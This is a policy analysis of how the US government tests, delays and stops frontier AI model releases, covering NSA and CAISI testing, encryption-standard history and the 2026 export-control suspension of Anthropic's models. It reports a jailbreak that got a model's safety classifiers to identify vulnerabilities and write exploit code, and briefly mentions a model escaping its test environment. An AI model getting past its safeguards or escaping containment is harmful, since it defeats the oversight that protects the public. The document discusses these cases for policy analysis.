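Earlier rules instead used a public threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the previous federal threshold at 10²⁶ operations and the one in the European Union's AI Act at 10²⁵. A company knows its own figure before training begins. But computation is a poor measure of danger, because better methods achieve the same ability with less of it, and a little extra training can greatly change what a finished model can do. De Mooy would use a public threshold only as a screen that tells companies to expect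 a review, and would keep the detailed tests secret. The government took a similar approach to export controls on encryption, publishing the key lengths that triggered the rules and classifying its assessment methods.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) consider how much danger is acceptable, drawing on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the numerical analysis of risk. Starr separated measuring a risk, which engineers do, from deciding how much of it people should bear, which in a democracy is up to the public and its representatives. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, comparable to the risks of ordinary life. Starr also thought that military organisations give too much weight to the survival of the state and too little to harm done to individuals.

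Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over these decisions. Fear of losing a race with China makes caution look dangerous, which puts pressure on defence agencies to accept AI systems that older engineering standards would reject. In the process, engineering terms lose their strict meaning, including "safety case", a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system can then pass a test when nobody has agreed what would count as failing. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet the same risk thresholds as other defence equipment.

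Their argument is strongest for a model inside a weapon or a targeting system, where engineers can try to estimate how often a part will fail. It is harder to apply to the release of a new model, because nobody knows how many attackers will use it or how much harm they will do, so any figure for deaths per year would be a guess. The paper also treats the military value of AI as unproven, a view that is out of date after the hacking results of 2026. Starr's distinction still holds despite both objections, and it counts against the NSA as much as against the companies. The agency can measure how well a model hacks, but it is a political choice how much risk of hacking the public should accept in return for a better model, and under the order an intelligence chief makes that choice in secret.

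### Getting access

A developer may ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get it early so they can repair their own systems. The public may get it some time after the partners do. According to De Mooy, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved organisations for two weeks. If a company gave the government the full 30 days and then gave partners two weeks, officials would have the model 44 days before the public. About 100 organisations are on the approved list, and nobody has published the criteria for joining it.

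An earlier outline seen by the news site Nextgov/FCW asked for a longer period, 90 days, according to Defense One, and the White House dropped that version after companies complained of overregulation. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that President Trump called off the first signing to avoid slowing innovation. The final order's clause disclaiming mandatory licences, preclearance and permits applies only to section 3. The order does not change agencies' powers under other laws, and later in June the government used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

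Officials finished the framework by its August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is unclassified except for its benchmarks and thresholds, but that the White House would not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. In September, CBS News found that the text was still confidential and that neither the government nor the companies had to disclose results or who had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to disclose that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

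The NSA wants access to "all" models, but access can mean several things. DiMolfetta notes that the agency might use a model through the company's own service, run a version inside a government network, or receive it for security testing. A company can usually cut off a customer who breaks the terms of its own service, but it has much less control over a copy on a classified network that its staff cannot enter. The order calls for limits on use and disclosure but leaves the details to negotiation. A careful agreement would specify which form of access a pre-release test requires, who may use the model during the test, and when the tester must delete it.

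Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate. As Ropes & Gray points out, their own governments may object if they hand an unreleased model to an American signals intelligence agency.

### Running the tests

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, began testing models in 2024 under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. It later renegotiated those agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities (NIST). Three more agreements in May 2026 brought the total to five leading developers. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, a record that any new tester would lack.

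Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in May that CAISI had far fewer staff and far less computing power than the companies whose products it tests (Gold, in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). The centre has also had trouble keeping leaders. ABC News reports that one director lasted days in April and that the next resigned after a few months.

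Under the order's window, testers could have about 2.5 models under test at a time, on average. Five companies like the invented one, each finishing six models a year, would produce 30 models a year. At 30 days per test, those models would need 900 model-days of testing (900 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5).

The average understates the staff needed. Each company would have a model in testing about half the time, and if their timetables were independent, four or five models would be in testing at once on about 18 per cent of days. With ten testers per model, the work would require 25 people on average and 50 on the busiest days. The 90 days in the earlier draft would have tripled the load to 2,700 model-days, or more than seven models at once on average.

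If CAISI divided its entire $10 million budget among those 30 models, it could spend about $333,000 on each. That would have to cover salaries, secure premises and the computing power to run some of the world's largest models. Its British counterpart, with about eight times the money, could spend about $2.7 million on each.

A government could also reduce the work by reserving the full 30 days for models that are clearly more capable than any already tested, and giving the others a five-day check. If ten of the 30 models needed the full test, the total would fall to 400 model-days, or about one model being tested at a time. The short check would need to be good enough to catch a model that had improved more than its developer realised.

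### Reporting the results

The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require a public report. Soon after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's account, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

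Senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's expertise and supported the order's security aims, but he asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he pointed out that CAISI's published work had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models and so helped businesses avoid them. He also wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together without either displacing the other.

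Some results should stay secret, at least for a time, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system would help attackers. Under De Mooy's proposal, the government would classify only the technical findings and publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

Such figures would help show whether the voluntary scheme is still voluntary. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The article does not identify the models or the legal power officials relied on. If the article is right, the American system already has something close to a veto over releases, and the companies and officials who know how it works are not describing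 it.

### How the 2024 memorandum divided the work

The United States had divided this work differently less than two years earlier. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the document Frazier criticised, which made the civilian institute that became CAISI the government's main contact for AI developers. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. The NSA's AI Security Center was to develop fast classified tests of how much a model could help hackers, and the Energy Department was to lead on nuclear and radiological dangers.

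This arrangement let companies deal mainly with a civilian office while the secret agencies tested for the things that only they knew about. The testers were also less likely to share a blind spot, because they looked for partly different dangers and had different information. Both the institute and the NSA were to test for hacking, however, so under the memorandum a system could pass the unclassified test but fail the classified one.

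In June 2026 the executive order gave the NSA director the power to decide which models the early-access scheme covers. This was the biggest change, since the NSA had contributed one test among several under the Biden memorandum, NSM-25, which NSPM-11 replaced three days after the order. CAISI remained industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It could now also test in classified settings, but it lost permission to publish.

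### The NSA's record in civilian encryption

The NSA has shared technical work with a civilian agency before. Since the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, has published encryption standards for civilian use with the NSA's help. The NSA had reason to want these standards strong, because Americans would rely on them, but also weak, because foreigners would use them too.

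Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the bureau published in 1977, began as an IBM design that the bureau asked the NSA to assess. Its key had 56 binary digits, or bits, so an attacker would have 2⁵⁶ possible keys to try, about 72 quadrillion. IBM had used 128 bits in earlier work. A Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, and a declassified NSA history later showed that the agency had wanted 48 bits. Each bit removed halves the number of keys to try, so a 48-bit key would have been 256 times easier to find.

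The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman calculated in 1977 that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try every DES key in about 20 hours. They estimated it would cost $20 million, which only a government, not a thief, could afford. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

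Critics also wrongly suspected a trap in the S-boxes, the tables that DES uses to replace one group of bits with another. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that traces how small differences between messages pass through a cipher, and DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM later explained that the designers had known about the attack in 1974 and had kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Outsiders could see at once that the short key left DES weak against a wealthy, patient attacker, but they needed more than a decade to clear the S-boxes of suspicion.

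After President Reagan extended the NSA's role to sensitive but unclassified information, Congress tried to settle who was in charge. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, responsible for security standards on unclassified federal computers. The bureau could draw on the NSA's technical advice.

Two years later, NIST and the NSA signed a working agreement. Three people from each agency would review proposed security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it could then go to the president. Neither agency could act on the matter until it was resolved. Congress had given the NSA a right to advise, and the agreement turned that into a power to delay indefinitely. Congress's auditors warned in 1989 that the agreement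 could undermine the role the Act had given NIST. Anyone who drafts a similar law for AI should expect the agencies to write such an agreement afterwards, and should use the law to limit what it may contain.

The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993, was an open attempt to serve both of the NSA's interests. It encrypted telephone calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher whose 80-bit key length allowed nearly 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. But every chip also had a permanent key, and two government offices each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit packet containing a 32-bit serial number, the call's 80-bit key encrypted with the permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum that showed whether the packet was valid. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves of the permanent key, decrypt the call's key and listen.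 A receiving chip would not decrypt a call that arrived without a valid packet.

The government let five outside experts examine Skipjack, the Clipper chip's cipher, in secret, and they correctly reported that it was strong. Their review covered only part of the system, and in 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a weakness in another part. The packets meant to give investigators a key were protected by a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller's computer could generate fake packets until one passed. The call would then go through with strong encryption and no usable key for investigators. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government soon gave up on the chip.

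The most damaging episode concerned random numbers, which computers need to make encryption keys. Computers usually produce these numbers by applying a formula to a short random seed, and anyone who can predict the output can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several random number generators, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG. It used an elliptic curve, a set of points on which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work backwards to find the number.

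The standard fixed two points on the curve, P and Q. At each step the generator held a secret number s. It released most of the x-coordinate of sQ as its output and used the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number. If the person who chose the points knew a number d for which P = dQ, that person could take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits to recover sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number and every later output. The numbers would still be very hard to predict for anyone without d.

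Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. They could not show that anybody had d, and NIST kept the generator. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST quickly advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG and then withdrew it. The NSA has not admitted that it held d, although Michael Wertheimer, a former research director at the agency, called its continued support for the generator after 2007 regrettable. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered that intruders had replaced Q with a point of their own in its firewalls, which used the same generator, and this let them exploit the weakness to eavesdrop.

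In 2014, an expert panel told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST had always had the formal authority to reject that advice, but it had too few people who could tell good advice from bad. It left a published warning unanswered for six years.

NIST did better when it opened its selection process to researchers worldwide. Between 1997 and 2001 it ran a public competition to replace the DES cipher, in which researchers attacked one another's designs, and it chose a Belgian cipher. The NSA advised NIST and later approved the winner for protecting classified information. NIST used a similar competition to choose the post-quantum standards that the NSA now wants everyone to adopt.

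AI testers cannot fully copy that method. Researchers can study a published cipher for decades, but a hacking benchmark loses its value once developers see the tasks, and it soon becomes too easy for new models. Experts with security clearances, or a second agency that builds its own tests, would have to do the outside checking.

### A tester that also uses the models

The NSA has a more direct interest in AI models than it had in any cipher, because it is a customer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in May the agency was close to a classified contract with Anthropic, even though its parent department had declared the company a supply chain risk. About six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to help it use Mythos, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Small Wars Journal (2026). DiMolfetta writes that the agency has used Mythos to test the defences of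 American military networks and to assess how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Its analysts also want AI to speed up searches of huge data stores, which now take days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

The conflict is sharpest over flaws that a software maker does not know about. If a model finds one during a test, the NSA's defenders have reason to tell the maker, who can fix it for everyone, while its spies have reason to keep it secret and use it against a foreign network until somebody else discovers it. The United States has an interagency process for weighing such choices, but the NSA acts as its secretariat.

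The same conflict can distort decisions about timing. An agency that gets access to a powerful hacking model a month early can use the model's discoveries before others can. Semafor argues that the framework's real purpose is to provide this head start, in attack as well as defence. That claim goes further than the public evidence, but an agency that benefits from the waiting period should not decide how long it lasts.

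Recent events also offer some evidence in the NSA's favour. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA then warned the public to adopt stronger encryption, sooner than the companies had anticipated. It would have had little reason to do so if it cared only about reading other people's messages. But the private talks began in the summer, and outsiders cannot tell what the agency did with the knowledge before it warned the public.

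Supporters of the NSA's role reply that nobody else can do the job. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. This is a serious argument where hacking tests are concerned. The NSA knows how real attacks on defended networks work and has tens of thousands of people at its Maryland headquarters, while CAISI's whole budget would barely pay for the testing load above. But the gap is partly a result of policy, since Britain has built a capable civilian tester by paying for one. Expertise in hacking also does not make the NSA a good judge of chemistry, deception or a product's value to hospitals.

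The NSA's skill is a reason for it to design hacking tests and help run them, but it doesn't justify the order's decision to let the agency's director alone determine how much hacking ability is too much. A civilian official could make that judgment using the test scores and the NSA's advice, subject to the same right of appeal that Congress gave the armed forces in 1946.

The agency could also separate its testers from the staff who break into foreign networks. A panel appointed by President Obama went further in 2013 and recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and spying branches in 2016, arguing that each needed the other's knowledge, and created a new cybersecurity directorate three years later. Such internal divisions are easy to change, so a firmer rule would require testers to tell the software's maker about every flaw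 a model finds during a review, unless a civilian official approves an exception in writing. Testers could send these reports through the clearinghouse that the order has already created under the Treasury to check software flaws and coordinate repairs.

Any such arrangement needs civilians who can tell whether the NSA's results are right. NIST lacked such people with Dual_EC_DRBG. They would need to repeat only some of the tests. In the example of five companies, a civilian team that independently repeated one test in five would run six a year. Those tests would take 180 model-days, or about half of one team's time.

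## Approving, limiting or stopping a release

After a model is tested, somebody still has to decide whether the developer may release it to everyone, to some customers or not at all. US officials made two such decisions about Anthropic's models in 2026, by voicing an objection in April and sending a legal order in June.

### What a sound decision needs

An official who stops a release should be able to name the law that allows it. Otherwise the company cannot tell an order from a request, and a court has no basis for reviewing the decision. The law, or a rule made under it, should also specify what kind of danger justifies stopping a release, how great it must be, and what it should be compared with. Without the comparison, an official could stop a new model for doing something that models already on the market do.

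The company needs notice of the concern, evidence its engineers can examine, and time to fix the fault or dispute it. In an emergency the notice may have to be very short, but then the order should lapse after a few days unless the official hears the company's reply and renews it. Ordinary reviews also need a deadline.

The official should give written reasons for the decision, in a classified annex if necessary, and should restrict the release no more than the danger requires. The official can switch off one function or exclude some customers before withdrawing the whole product. The company should be able to appeal to someone other than the official who decided. The rules should also state what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. Automatic approval means a slow reviewer loses the chance to object, while automatic refusal penalizes the company for the reviewer's delay and lets an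 agency block a model without ever giving a reason.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for most of these things after the June order. In a letter that the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked the commerce secretary 12 questions, including whether rival models had the same ability, whether the company had a chance to fix the problem, what would get the restriction lifted, and who would decide.

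### The April objection to wider Mythos access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April. Because of the model's hacking ability, the company offered it only to about 50 organisations, which used it to repair their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing. Later that month Anthropic proposed adding about 70 more. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

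Officials gave two reasons for blocking wider access to Mythos. The first was security. A small group in a private online forum had recently gained unauthorised access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The second was computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less of it than its competitors and feared that more users would limit the government's own access. The NSA was already using the model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

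A regulator could properly raise the security ground with any developer. The second ground is the government's complaint, as a customer, about its place in the queue for computing power. If the government needs guaranteed capacity, it can buy a reserved share of the company's computing power, and the security review can then proceed separately from its interest as a customer.

The objection delayed the expansion by about five weeks. On June 2 Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, about twice as many as it had first proposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of collaboration with partners, industry and the government. By then officials had gained a say in which organisations were admitted. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic submitted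 111 names, which the administration approved, and later told officials that it had admitted about 50 more. When the company took several days to name them, officials began to consider export controls.

One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (Tom's Hardware, citing Wired) identifies the company and reports that the White House ordered Anthropic to revoke the company's access. Anthropic did so, and the administration held off on export controls for the moment, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

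### How an objection binds without an order

Nobody has cited a law that required Anthropic to wait in April or to submit a list in May. The company had other reasons to comply. It was fighting the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation in court, while the White House was drafting an executive action that might let other agencies buy its models despite the designation. A company in that position can lose a great deal by defying the White House, even if officials never mention a penalty.

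The government's formal powers add to the pressure on developers. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was describing what could happen to a developer that did not follow the executive order's voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026). OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Sam Altman wrote in a post that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

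An informal objection is quick, can protect secrets, and lets both sides change their minds without losing face. But it leaves no written record for a rival, a customer or a judge to examine, and the official who makes it doesn't have to say what would satisfy the government. One rule would keep most of the speed: any official who asks a developer to delay or restrict a release must confirm the request in writing within, say, two days, and state whether the company is free to refuse.

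### The June letter

Anthropic released two more models on June 9, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block hazardous requests. A jailbreak is a trick for getting past such safeguards, and a sufficiently broad one would give every Fable customer the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

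Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within two days. Its researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday, June 11. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow.

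Accounts of those calls differ. Sacks wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company was given 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. It "did not provide specific details" of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

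It was an "is informed" letter. Exporters normally check published rules to find out whether they need a licence. In an "is informed" letter, the export control office privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item, effective immediately. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model.

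The letter cited two legal provisions. The first, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security demand a licence for specific exports when there is an "unacceptable risk" that they will serve military intelligence bodies in China, Russia or certain other countries. The bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies. According to the text on FindLaw, these include controls imposed "by informing a person that a license is required".

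Both provisions fit the case poorly. The regulation concerns military spies in a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreign person. The statute applies to technologies that the government has first identified through an interagency process. Under the U.S. Code, that process involves the secretaries of defense, energy and state. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed it.

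It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A Fable customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers and receives an answer, but never obtains the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of software as outside export control. The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

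The government's position has some support. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, notes that export controls have always covered intangible technology. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework at least plausible, because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answer about a cyberattack might qualify. Commerce could also argue that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the rules on releases to foreign nationals exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access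 to a model a controlled release.

The department's legal position was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights and weakest for ordinary customers. No court has ruled on the question. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned.

### From foreign users to everyone

The letter did not bar Americans from using either model. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company switched off both models for all users. Checking each person who logged in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many businesses build a model into their own software, which passes requests to it automatically. An American firm's sales program might send Fable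 a question from an employee in Spain, and Anthropic would see only that the request came from the firm.

Being able to apply for a licence helped little, because applications faced a presumption of denial and the bureau had reportedly stopped issuing licences on time. The ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) raised these reports of delays with Commerce in July.

Anthropic instead negotiated with the Commerce Department, which had blocked its models. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick granted an exemption that let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first because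 the department could name its users.

Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan, the secretary's letter based the decision on Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

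Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out fuller commitments. The company will give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic engineers will be available during the tests. The company will also share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. The government thus secured through negotiation much of what a licensing law would have required, though only from one company.

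Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. But it produced more false alarms during routine coding, and some users complained that Fable 5 had come back worse, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports.

On the public evidence, the jailbreak did not justify a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company has an interest in that finding, but it named the models, including two from OpenAI, so others can check. The government has published no assessment of its own. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that reports of a China-linked group using the bypass rest on anonymous sources, and Anthropic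 says officials never mentioned such a group to it. Officials may have had classified reasons for acting, but if so, they could have shown them to someone at the company with a security clearance.

Commerce could also have issued a narrower order. Fable 5 already sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Commerce could have asked Anthropic to send that model every request to examine code for security flaws until the new classifier was ready. That would have inconvenienced programmers for two weeks without affecting other users.

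| Requirement | April objection | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None cited | Two export control provisions, neither a good fit |
| Stated standard | Two concerns, with no level of security or computing power that would meet them | Risk of foreign military intelligence use, with no test for how strong safeguards must be |
| Notice | Officials objected before the expansion | Hours at most, on either side's account |
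| Deadline | None | Immediate effect, with no expiry date |
| Written reasons | None published | A letter without technical details |
| Narrow remedy | Yes: existing users kept access | No: it covered all foreign persons, and everyone lost access |
| Appeal | No formal decision to appeal against | Talks with the department that issued the letter |
| Rule on silence | None, so the company waited | None, so the stop continued until Lutnick lifted it |

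The June letter did much more damage than the milder April objection, but it was the better procedure in one respect, because it was easier to scrutinize. It was a written order under a named law, so a customer could sue and members of Congress could ask precise questions. The April objection left critics almost nothing to examine.

### A civilian department made the hardest stop

The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, cited national security when it imposed the most drastic restriction of the year. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. According to S&P Global, the departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications but need not approve an "is informed" letter. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, another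 part of Commerce. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Commerce stopped two models in one evening, which counts against the argument, often made for a military veto, that civilians would be too slow or too timid to stop a dangerous model. The way it did so also counts against trusting civilian agencies to be open and to weigh commercial and scientific interests. A civilian secretary acted by private letter, on a theory about foreign military intelligence, with less consultation than a routine licence application would get.

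If the order had needed a military signature, the Defense Department's technical staff might have asked for better evidence. But the department could hardly have been a neutral check, because its secretary, Pete Hegseth, was in a legal fight with Anthropic and publicly celebrated the order. The State Department's signature might have been more useful, since allied governments also lost access. Japan's government began approaching OpenAI and Google instead.

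Kessler expects public rules for the whole industry and told the committee, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). In Congress, one Democrat and one Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment. The bill would let CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, order developers to build in a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to CyberScoop. A clear statute would resolve the doubts about legal authority, but without the other items in the table, CISA could use that authority to repeat what Commerce did.

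Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company and the administration therefore agree that this power should exist but disagree about how officials used it.

### The cost of delay and the cost of a mistake

Delaying the release of an AI model that finds security flaws leaves those flaws in place. By early June, the first 50 or so partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*.

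Those figures allow a rough estimate of how many discoveries the April objection delayed. The partners each found about 200 serious flaws in about eight weeks, or 25 a week. If the 70 proposed newcomers had worked at the same rate, a five-week delay would have postponed the discovery of about 8,750 flaws (70 × 25 × 5). The true figure is probably lower, since the first group included some of the world's largest software makers. Anthropic also admits that people cannot check and repair flaws as fast as the model finds them, so some of the 8,750 would have waited to be fixed.

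In June ordinary customers lost more, and the loss to defenders was harder to measure. In an open letter, 76 security experts warned that the order hindered defenders and gave adversaries an advantage (AI Pulse, *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US Government to Lift Export Control*, 2026).

How much weight to give the risk that a release can't be undone depends on how the developer distributes the model. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on computers that it or its cloud partners control, and it shut the model off within hours. Published weights can't be recalled. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes the irony that open-weight models have escaped export restrictions for this reason. The government was strictest with the kind of model it could most easily have stopped later.

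A pre-release review is less valuable if the company can quickly withdraw a model after release. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of new models are dangerous and that a 30-day review catches 70 per cent of those. The review then prevents a dangerous release 3.5 per cent of the time, but the public loses 30 days of the model's benefits every time. The review is worthwhile if the harm from a dangerous release would exceed the value of about 857 days of benefits (30 ÷ 0.035). If the company can withdraw a hosted model fast enough to avoid 90 per cent of the harm, the review prevents only the remaining 10 per cent, so the harm without a withdrawal would have to exceed the value of about 8,570 days of benefits.

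Recalling a model never fully reverses its release. An attacker who used Fable for three days would keep whatever flaws the model had found, and a rival might keep enough answers to train a cheaper copy. A model that could help someone make a pandemic virus might do irreparable harm in a single conversation, so a long delay makes sense even if the model is hosted. For most hosted models, though, a short review followed by close monitoring and a well-drafted power to stop the release is better than a long wait.

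### A 30-day hold on a 60-day cycle

The hypothetical company from earlier finishes a model every 60 days, about the same pace Anthropic kept between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. If officials used the whole 30-day window for every model, the company would still release six a year, each a month late. The newest public model would be 60 days old on average, counting from the day engineers finished it, compared with 30 days without the hold.

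A month's hold may matter more to the company than to its customers. If a foreign rival usually matches each model 45 days after its completion, the hold cuts the company's time alone on the market from 45 days to 15. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, nearly a third of a cycle. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) takes the view that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had already forced Anthropic by mid-July to drop a plan to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions.

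Reviews that overrun do much worse damage because the delays accumulate. Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days, starting on day 0, and a single team tests them one at a time, taking 75 days over each. The first model waits 75 days. The sixth, finished on day 300, waits 150 days, until day 450. By then the company has finished two more models, and customers are getting one that its engineers consider obsolete.

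Drafters also have to decide which changes to a model restart the review period. Suppose testers find a flaw on day 20 and the company fixes it by day 25. If the fix restarts the 30-day review, the model comes out on day 55, just before its successor is ready. Developers would learn to put off fixing small faults until after the release. A better rule would keep the original deadline when a company only strengthens its safeguards, and allow a short extension, perhaps seven days, when it retrains the model.

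The rule for a missed deadline can depend on whether the model can be recalled after release. If officials haven't decided on a hosted model by the deadline, the company should be free to release it, because they can still act afterwards. If the company wants to publish weights, which can't be recalled, the hold could continue for one more fixed period, but only if a named senior official signs written reasons for it before the first period ends.

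## Vetting and approving the people who work on advanced AI

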